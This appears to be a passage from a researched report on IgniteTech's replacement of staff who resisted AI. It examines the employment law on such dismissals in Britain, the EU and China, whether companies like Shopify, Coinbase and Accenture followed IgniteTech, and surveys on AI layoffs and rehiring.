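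Refusing to use AI would usually fall under misconduct. In *Cresswell v Board of Inland Revenue* (1984), tax staff refused to operate a new computer system, and the High Court held that employees must adapt to new methods of doing the same job. The employer must provide the necessary training and can't demand a skill so specialised that staff could not reasonably be expected to learn it. Writing prompts is unlikely to be that hard to learn. *The AI Conscientious Objector*, by the British payroll software supplier Cintra, advises employers to find out why somebody refuses, consider adjustments and follow the disciplinary code of Acas, the public conciliation service, before treating refusal as misconduct.

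Slow learning is a performance issue, so an employer should normally give a warning, support and time to improve. IgniteTech did something like this on AI Mondays, when it told people near the bottom of the ranking that they were at risk. Those it cut straight after the self-assessment seem to have had less warning, and anyone replaced on the first day would have had none. Starting with replacement, as Vaughan wishes he had, would therefore be hard to do lawfully in Britain.

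Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a dismissal is for redundancy only if the employer needs fewer employees to do work of a particular kind, or expects to, or is closing the business or workplace. Replacing an accountant with an AI innovation specialist who does the accounts does not meet that test, because the company needs as much accounting as before. *North Riding Garages v Butterwick* (1967) is close to Vaughan's situation. New owners took over a garage and dismissed a workshop manager of 30 years' standing who could not cope with their methods. The court held that he was not redundant, since the garage still needed a workshop manager.

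The distinction affects money as well as fairness, because redundant employees with two years' service are entitled to a statutory payment that people dismissed for misconduct or poor performance do not get. An employer could argue that AI has changed a job so much that it is now a different kind of work. That argument may become more convincing as programmers turn to supervising coding agents, but in 2023 most of IgniteTech's staff would have been doing the same work with a chatbot's help.

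### Consultation in the European Union and court rulings in China

The EU's Collective Redundancies Directive of 1998 applies when an employer dismisses many people for reasons "not related to the individual workers concerned". The threshold varies by country. It may be 20 people in 90 days, or between 10 and 30 in 30 days depending on the size of the workplace. The employer must consult workers' representatives in good time, with a view to reaching an agreement. They have to discuss ways to avoid or reduce the dismissals, and help with redeployment or retraining. The employer must also notify the authorities, and the dismissals normally cannot take effect until 30 days after that.

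Whether the directive would cover IgniteTech's dismissals depends on the reasons for them. Dismissing one person for refusing AI is an individual matter, and dismissing someone for a low score may be too. The reset at Khoros looks more like a collective dismissal, because Vaughan accused nobody there of resisting AI and said that everyone received the decisions at the same time. A separate 2002 directive requires larger employers to consult on decisions likely to change the organisation of work substantially. A company-wide AI mandate could therefore require consultation before anyone lost their job.

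Under China's Labour Contract Law, an employer may dismiss a worker for being unable to do the job only if the worker still cannot do it after training or a move to another post. The employer may also dismiss a worker if a major change in circumstances makes the contract impossible to perform and the two sides cannot agree on new terms.

Chinese companies have tried to use the second ground to justify dismissals over AI. Jungco's *Chinese Court Sets Limits on AI-Driven Firings*, citing Futurism and Xinhua, reports that courts in Hangzhou rejected one company's argument that adopting AI had made it impossible to continue an employee's contract. Other Chinese courts have reportedly reached similar decisions, treating the adoption of AI as a business choice. The Hangzhou case concerned technology taking over work. An employer that still needs a person in the job would find it harder to argue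 that the contract cannot continue, and if it blamed the employee's lack of skill, it would first have to offer training or another post.

### Claims against IgniteTech

The public record does not show whether IgniteTech's dismissals were legal. Determining that would require knowing where each person worked, whether they were an employee or a contractor, the terms of their contract and the reason the company gave for dismissing them. In the United States it would also require the ages of those who left and stayed, and the number who left in each 90-day period. Neither Coyle's unflattering account nor Vaughan's clear conscience establishes whether the company complied with the law.

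No former employee appears to have brought a public claim over the dismissals of 2023 and 2024, but that is weak evidence that the dismissals were lawful. Companies often require people to waive their claims in return for severance pay or to settle disputes in private arbitration, though neither is known to have happened at IgniteTech. American workers also have only 180 or 300 days, depending on the state, to file most discrimination complaints with the federal authorities. For people who left in spring 2024, the longer deadline passed in early 2025, several months before Fortune published Vaughan's account of why the company had replaced them.

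## Whether other companies have followed

IBTimes UK claimed in its summary of a June 2026 story about Vaughan that IgniteTech's decision is changing how businesses innovate. But the story names no business that has changed anything, and it ends by saying it is uncertain whether others will take a similar path. Stoller, who covered Vaughan's remarks for Fortune, doesn't name any company that has followed IgniteTech either.

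If other companies have followed IgniteTech, at least one should have replaced much of its staff with people chosen for their commitment to AI, as IgniteTech did. It should have done so after August 2025, when Fortune's interview made the case widely known, and it should have cited IgniteTech as an example.

Counting only companies that cite IgniteTech could miss some imitators, because an executive who copied such an unpopular decision might prefer not to say where the idea came from. But without that requirement, the count would include every company that became stricter about AI after August 2025, even those that were going to do so anyway. A company that copied IgniteTech without saying so could probably still be recognized by its method, since it is unusual to rank a whole workforce by its use of AI and then refill most of the jobs.

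The replacement at Khoros matches the method best, but Vaughan carried it out himself, about two months before the Fortune interview.

News reports about AI at work tend to mix three practices. Some employers require staff to use AI, some dismiss people who don't, and some cut jobs because they expect AI to do the work. IgniteTech required AI use and dismissed people over it, but hired others to replace them.

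### Requiring staff to use AI

The best-known AI mandate came from Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the Canadian e-commerce company Shopify. According to BetaKit's *Shopify CEO Tobi Lütke tells employees to prove AI can't do the job*, Lütke sent staff a memo on March 20, 2025, and later posted it on X because he believed somebody was leaking it. Teams that wanted more staff or resources would first have to show that AI could not do the work. Nolan (2025) described this in Fortune as a condition for any new hire.

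Willison (2025), a programmer, quoted the memo on his blog. In it, Lütke told anyone hoping to opt out "you are welcome to try", but said he could not see it working. Shopify would also add questions about AI to its performance reviews. Lütke did not threaten in this passage to dismiss anyone. Vaughan blamed slow adoption on a lack of belief, but Lütke called using AI well "an unobvious skill" and thought many people gave up when their first prompt disappointed them. Lütke's explanation gives an employer more reason to teach people.

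Other companies had similar policies by the summer of 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported in July that a manager at the language-learning company Duolingo had told her team to try AI first for every task and spend 10% of their time learning about it. That is half the time IgniteTech set aside on AI Mondays. A spokesperson said Duolingo "was not the first company to do this". Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, wanted AI to take over tedious tasks so that Box could reinvest the savings.

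These mandates came before the IgniteTech story became famous in August 2025, so its fame can't have prompted them. Vaughan had discussed the replacement at a Financial Times conference in November 2024, where another chief executive could have heard about it, but nothing suggests that Lütke did. The mandates may have helped to make IgniteTech famous, because they were in the news by August 2025 and gave Fortune a reason to interview Vaughan about a replacement that had ended more than a year earlier.

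Enforcement has since become stricter. aixfiles' *Companies Are Starting to Enforce AI Use* cites a Wall Street Journal report of February 24 that Meta, Google and other technology companies take employees' AI use into account in performance reviews. By November 2026 some employers required staff to use a set number of tokens (the fragments of text that AI models process) or spend a set amount of time on AI platforms, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026).

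Token counts are easier to check than the self-assessments IgniteTech used, but they are an even worse measure of the quality of someone's work. "You can consume a lot of tokens without creating a lot of value," Arvind Karunakaran, who studies management at Stanford, told the Post. According to research he co-authored, mandates may raise productivity at first, but employees later feel devalued and find ways to meet the requirement without thinking. Vaughan might reply that he hired people who didn't need a mandate for this reason.

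The executives who impose these rules often use AI very little. In March, Fortune (2026) reported on a survey of more than 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nearly 70% used AI at work for less than an hour a week, and 28% never used it.

Micha Kaufman, the chief executive of the freelance marketplace Fiverr, warned his staff in 2025 that AI was coming for their jobs and for his. A year later he told other chief executives, "If you're not practicing, don't preach" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *The AI era has a message for every CEO*). He also complained that chief executives treat AI as a training problem. Vaughan would agree with this complaint, but Kaufman's remedy begins with the executives' own behaviour.

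### Dismissing people who do not use AI

Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange, is the clearest case of a well-known company firing people for not taking up AI. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, described what happened on a podcast, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported on August 25 in *Coinbase CEO urged engineers to use AI*. Coinbase had bought licences for the coding assistants GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Armstrong heard that it might take several quarters to get all the engineers started, so he posted on Slack that they had until the end of the week. Anyone who missed the deadline had to meet him on Saturday to explain why.

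Some had good reasons, such as having just returned from a trip. "Some of them didn't, and they got fired," said Armstrong, who did not say how many.

Armstrong's rule demanded much less than IgniteTech's. Engineers only had to set up the tools, and he told them they didn't have to use them every day until they had some training. It is easy to check whether somebody has set up a program, so Armstrong was less likely to mistake a slow learner for a resister. A week is too short to tell refusal from a busy schedule, but the meeting gave people a chance to explain. Coinbase's approach shows that an employer can make clear that it is serious about AI without ranking all its staff or replacing most of them.

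The dismissals Armstrong described probably came too early for Fortune's interview with Vaughan to have inspired them. Fortune reported Armstrong's account only eight days after publishing the interview.

Accenture's cuts were about skills rather than refusal to use AI. Julie Sweet, the consulting firm's chief executive, told investors on September 25, 2025, that Accenture was removing people for whom retraining was "not a viable path for the skills we need". News reports often quote this remark on its own, but in Accenture's *Fourth Quarter Fiscal 2025 Financial Results Conference Call Transcript* (2025) it directly follows her statement that retraining existing staff was the firm's "primary strategy". Accenture had by then trained more than 550,000 of its 779,000 people in the basics of generative AI.

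The firm expected to spend about $865 million on the programme, which included severance pay and the sale of two businesses it had acquired. It had already recorded $615 million of this in the quarter ending August 31, so it must have planned the cuts before or around the time of the Vaughan interview.

Mathrubhumi's *Accenture CEO on 11,000 job cuts* reported that Accenture had laid off more than 11,000 people in three months. That number seems to come from the fall in total headcount, from 791,000 to 779,000. Resignations and new hires also affect headcount, so the actual number of layoffs could be higher or lower.

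Like IgniteTech, Accenture was at least partly replacing people with other people. Sweet said the firm was letting people go "so we can get more of the skills in we need", and it expected its headcount to grow in the following year. But the net fall of 12,000 was about 1.5% of its staff, and it tried training first. In April, Fortune (2026) put the restructuring charges at $923 million and reported that Accenture had told analysts to expect a larger workforce by the end of the year.

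The headline of Ellis's November 2025 Wall Street Journal article, "Use AI or You're Fired", suggests that such dismissals were becoming common. But the article's account of an AI ranking and of Greg Coyle's dismissal comes from IgniteTech, so it cannot show that IgniteTech influenced other companies. Newspapers often group companies that are doing similar things, but that does not show that any of them learned from another.

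A survey gives a rough idea of how many employers have fired people for refusing to use AI. CXM's *Majority of U.S. Companies Now Require AI Use, Survey Finds* describes a poll of 1,295 American business leaders by AIResumeBuilder.com, a service for job seekers. 58% said their company required at least some staff to use AI, and one in ten of that group said their company had fired people who refused. That is about 6% of all respondents, or roughly 75. The figure doesn't show how many people each company fired.

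Evidence from workers suggests something similar but is not conclusive. *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*, by James and Pendell for the polling firm Gallup, compared laid-off workers with people who were still employed. In early 2026, 62% of the laid-off workers used AI once a year or less, compared with 50% of the employed. The difference remained after Gallup adjusted for age, education and industry.

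The gap was wider in technology. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Workers Who Rarely Use AI Face Triple the Layoff Risk* (2026) reports Gallup's estimates that technology workers who use AI less than once a month have an 18% risk of being laid off, compared with 6% for those who use it more. The survey covered more than 23,000 workers, of whom 660 had been laid off. Only 13% of those 660 came from technology, so the estimates for that industry rely on fewer than 90 laid-off workers.

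Some employers may have laid people off because they did not use AI. But people who rarely use it may also work on older products or for struggling companies, where layoffs are more likely anyway. Only 1% of the laid-off workers named AI or automation as the main reason for their layoff. Gallup also did not ask about dismissals for refusing to use AI, and people who lost their jobs that way might not call it a layoff.

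### Cutting jobs because AI does the work

On May 5, 2026, Coinbase announced that it would lay off 14% of its staff, or just under 700 people. *Coinbase didn't just lay off 14% of its staff due to AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, attributed the cuts partly to a downturn in the cryptocurrency market but mainly to a new way of working. Managers would do hands-on work as well as supervise, and each would have at least 15 people reporting to them. Some teams might consist of one person directing AI agents that do the work of engineers, designers and product managers.

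An engineer who met Armstrong's deadline in 2025 could thus have lost the same job a year later. Learning to use AI protects people from being dismissed for not using it, but it may not protect them much once their employer decides that AI lets it manage with fewer staff.

Block, a payments company, and Snap, which runs Snapchat, have also laid off large numbers of people and cited advances in AI. It is hard to know how far AI caused such cuts. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has warned of "AI washing", in which companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. Aleksandar Tomic of Boston College told Quiroz-Gutierrez that investors dislike hearing about business problems but may push up a company's share price if it says it is becoming more efficient.

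Employers cite AI as a reason for job cuts more often than they used to. According to Forkast, the firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 87,714 job cuts that US employers attributed to AI from January to May 2026, compared with 54,836 in all of 2025. May accounted for 38,579 of them, or 44%. Puri (2026) reported in *AI Layoffs Reach Record Pace* that the monthly number fell sharply from June to August.

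Surveys of executives suggest that AI's overall effect on employment has been small. The Atlanta Fed (2026) found that companies reported a negligible effect on headcount in 2025 and expected almost none in 2026, though large companies expected a reduction of 0.8%. *Firm Data on AI*, evidently the source of Fortune's figures on how little executives use AI, found that more than 80% of companies reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The companies surveyed expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

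Statistics like these could not show whether other companies had copied IgniteTech, even if many had, because a company that replaces its staff keeps the same headcount. Evidence would have to come from turnover figures, job adverts or accounts by the people involved.

The table compares the main cases with IgniteTech's. None of the companies cites IgniteTech in these accounts of what it did.

| Company | What it did | Timing | Compared with IgniteTech's method |
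|---|---|---|---|
| Shopify | Required all staff to use AI | March 2025 | No replacement |
| Duolingo | Told staff to try AI first | By July 2025 | No replacement |
| Coinbase | Fired engineers who had not set up AI tools | By August 2025 | Similar reason, but a simpler test and no known mass hiring |
| Accenture | Removed people it thought it could not retrain | From summer 2025 | Some replacement, on a much smaller scale |
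| Meta and Google | Considered AI use in performance reviews | Reported in February 2026 | No replacement |
| Coinbase | Laid off 14% of staff | May 2026 | Fewer jobs, with AI doing more of the work |

Accenture comes closest, but no company in the table passes more than one part of the test. A smaller private company could have copied IgniteTech without press coverage. Vaughan had replaced most of his own staff by early 2024, but few people heard about it until the following year.

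### What executives say they will do

The strongest evidence that other companies may follow comes from Writer's second survey, in which some employees admitted to "sabotage". Writer announced in April 2026 that 60% of executives "plan to lay off employees who can't or won't use AI". All the executives surveyed worked at companies that allow staff to use generative AI.

Writer's headline made the result sound more definite. It changed 60% of executives to "60% of Companies", although several executives may have worked for the same company. It also changed "can't or won't use AI" to "Won't Adopt AI", although someone who can't use AI may be trying hard to learn. The announcement omits the survey question, so it is unclear whether respondents had definite plans or merely agreed with a statement about what their company might do. The 60% figure also counts executives equally, whether they expected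 to dismiss two people or thousands.

Other surveys give much lower figures for related questions.

| Survey | Respondents | Statement | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer, 2026 | 1,200 executives in the US and Europe | They plan to lay off people who can't or won't use AI | 60% |
| Writer, 2026 | The same executives | Their company is making layoffs because of AI | 69% |
| KPMG, 2026 | Chief executives of large US companies | They plan to reduce their workforce this year because of AI investments | 9% |
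| AIResumeBuilder.com | 1,295 US business leaders | Their company requires AI use and has fired people who refused | About 6% |

The KPMG result comes from Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026). In the same survey, 55% of the chief executives expected AI to increase their hiring in 2026, and 36% expected no change.

Writer's 60% and KPMG's 9% could both be right, because an employer that dismisses people who don't use AI and hires others in their place, as IgniteTech did, does not reduce its workforce. But Writer's figure of 69% for layoffs already under way is hard to reconcile with KPMG's 9%, or with the Atlanta Fed's finding that AI had hardly affected headcount. The wording may explain some of the difference, since a company that lays off one team and expands another could truthfully report layoffs but no reduction in its workforce. Writer's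 sample may also have contained unusually keen users of AI. In either case, its 60% is weak evidence of what most employers will do.

Writer gains if employers treat slow adoption as an urgent problem, but it does not recommend dismissals. Its chief executive, May Habib, said in the same announcement that "Layoffs are not a viable AI strategy". She wants companies to redesign work around people and AI agents, and Writer sells software for doing this.

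Even if all 60% carry out their plans, they will not necessarily have copied Vaughan. Writer did not report asking where executives got the idea, and managers have long rewarded people who are good with a new technology at the expense of those who are not. In the survey, 77% of executives said people who refuse to become proficient with AI would not be considered for promotion. Withholding promotions puts pressure on staff without the cost of replacing them, so it may well become the more common policy.

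### Regret and rehiring after AI layoffs

Articles warning employers against AI layoffs often state that 55% of employers who made them regret it, but they describe the figure's source differently. Crumley (2026), in *55 Percent of Leaders Regret AI Layoffs*, credits a Forrester survey, as does TNW's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*. Harver's *Why 55% of Employers Now Regret AI-Driven Layoffs* took the figure from Computerworld's report on Forrester's predictions for 2026. IBTimes UK's *55% of Companies That Slashed Jobs for AI Now Regret It* (2026) credits Forrester but adds that Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, found an almost identical figure.

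In April 2025 Orgvue reported that 39% of the business leaders it surveyed had made staff redundant because of AI, and that 55% of those leaders admitted making wrong decisions about the redundancies. Forrester published its predictions that autumn. It may have repeated Orgvue's 55% figure or run a separate survey that happened to give the same result.

Orgvue's wording is weaker than the headlines. A leader who made wrong decisions may have dismissed the wrong people or too many people, and may still think some cuts were right. The 55% also applies only to leaders who had made such redundancies, so it represents about 21% of everyone surveyed (0.55 × 0.39).

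Both versions of the figure also date from 2025, though articles from July and September 2026 report that employers "now" regret their cuts. The figure therefore cannot include regret over the record number of AI layoffs in May 2026.

Many of the same articles report a forecast that employers will reverse half of all layoffs attributed to AI. In *Predictions 2026*, Forrester expects the jobs to return quietly, offshore or at lower wages. According to Human Resources Director's *When AI redundancies backfire*, Gartner similarly expects that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed customer service cuts to AI will rehire people for similar work, perhaps under different job titles.

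Figures on rehiring that has already happened vary widely, mainly because they count different things.

| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Visier | Laid-off employees rehired by the same company, whatever the reason for the layoff | 5.3% |
| Robert Half | Companies that cut jobs because of AI and have since rehired | 29–32% |
| Careerminds | Organisations that have rehired for 25% to 50% of the jobs they cut because of AI | 32.7% |
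| Careerminds | Organisations that have rehired for more than half of those jobs | 35.6% |

The largest analysis is by Visier, which makes software for analysing workforces. Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* reports that Visier examined data on 2.4 million employees at 142 companies. Its rehiring rate of 5.3% includes layoffs that had nothing to do with AI. The rate has been fairly stable since 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT was released, so most of this rehiring can't be a response to failed automation. It has risen recently, but Andrea Derler of Visier told Axios that the cause is hard to identify.

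Tilo's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts* reported the Careerminds figures, which come from a poll of 600 human-resources professionals at organisations that had made layoffs in the previous year. Even if every organisation had rehired for only the smallest share in its range, the average would be about 26% of the jobs (0.356 × 50% + 0.327 × 25%), five times Visier's rate.

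Much of the difference probably arises because Careerminds counts jobs and Visier counts people. If a company lays off ten support agents and later hires ten new people to do the same work, it has refilled all ten jobs without rehiring anyone it laid off. The Careerminds figures also rely on what respondents remembered or believed, whereas Visier used employment data.

Some large employers have announced that they are hiring again. Crumley names Ford, Booz Allen Hamilton, Alphabet, IBM and the railway company CSX. According to Crumley, AI automated less or cost more than they had expected, or managers found that experienced people had to check its work. Ford's recruitment includes hundreds of engineers, some of them former employees, who will work on improving its AI.

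This evidence is mostly about automation. The employers expected software to do certain jobs and found that they still needed people, whereas IgniteTech expected to need people all along. Vaughan intended to refill most of the jobs he emptied, so the measure Careerminds uses would make IgniteTech look like one of the most regretful companies. Asking the original staff to come back, or hiring them as consultants to explain the old code, would be a sign of regret, but he mentions neither in his public accounts. He says he regrets having waited too long.

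Ford's experience is more relevant, because a company that replaces its staff can lose their knowledge whether people or AI replace them. Charles Poon, a vice president in charge of vehicle hardware engineering, said Ford had paid too little attention to the experience of its "most knowledgeable engineers". Ford now wants to use that experience to improve its AI. IgniteTech could have done the same only with engineers who were willing to help.

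Forrester's forecast also describes something close to the usual practice of ESW Capital, IgniteTech's owner, which is to replace expensive workers with cheaper ones. Employers that dismiss people because of AI and then fill their jobs offshore at lower wages do the same, even if they didn't plan to. If that becomes common, more companies will resemble ESW's, but because of lower wages rather than Vaughan's ideas about belief.

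### Attention from other executives

Vaughan has reached a large audience of executives since the Fortune interview. IgniteTech's news page lists a keynote interview with Andrew Hill of the Financial Times at the newspaper's Future of AI Summit in London in November 2025, an appearance on The CEO Project Podcast, and an article that groups him with the chief executives of Amazon, Salesforce and IBM. This attention shows that people want to hear about the replacement, but a conference audience may listen to an extreme case out of curiosity or to avoid the same mistakes.

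At least one of Vaughan's speaking invitations is weak evidence that other companies are interested in his approach, let alone that they have followed it. He gave a keynote at the Generative AI Expo in 2026, and IgniteTech was the event's exclusive presenting sponsor. Trade events often give sponsors a speaking slot in return for their money, so the organisers may have invited him mainly because of the sponsorship.

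The organisers of another conference seem to have assumed that their audience would not copy him. Section's *Rebuilding a Company with AI DNA* advertises a conversation between Vaughan and Taylor Malmsheimer, an executive at Section, which teaches companies to use AI. The questions include what leaders should change first if they "can't replace 80% of their workforce", and what Vaughan would do differently if he had to make the change with his existing staff. An executive might introduce AI Mondays after the session, which would be a form of influence, but that would mean adopting the training, the part of the programme that Vaughan now wishes he had not started with.
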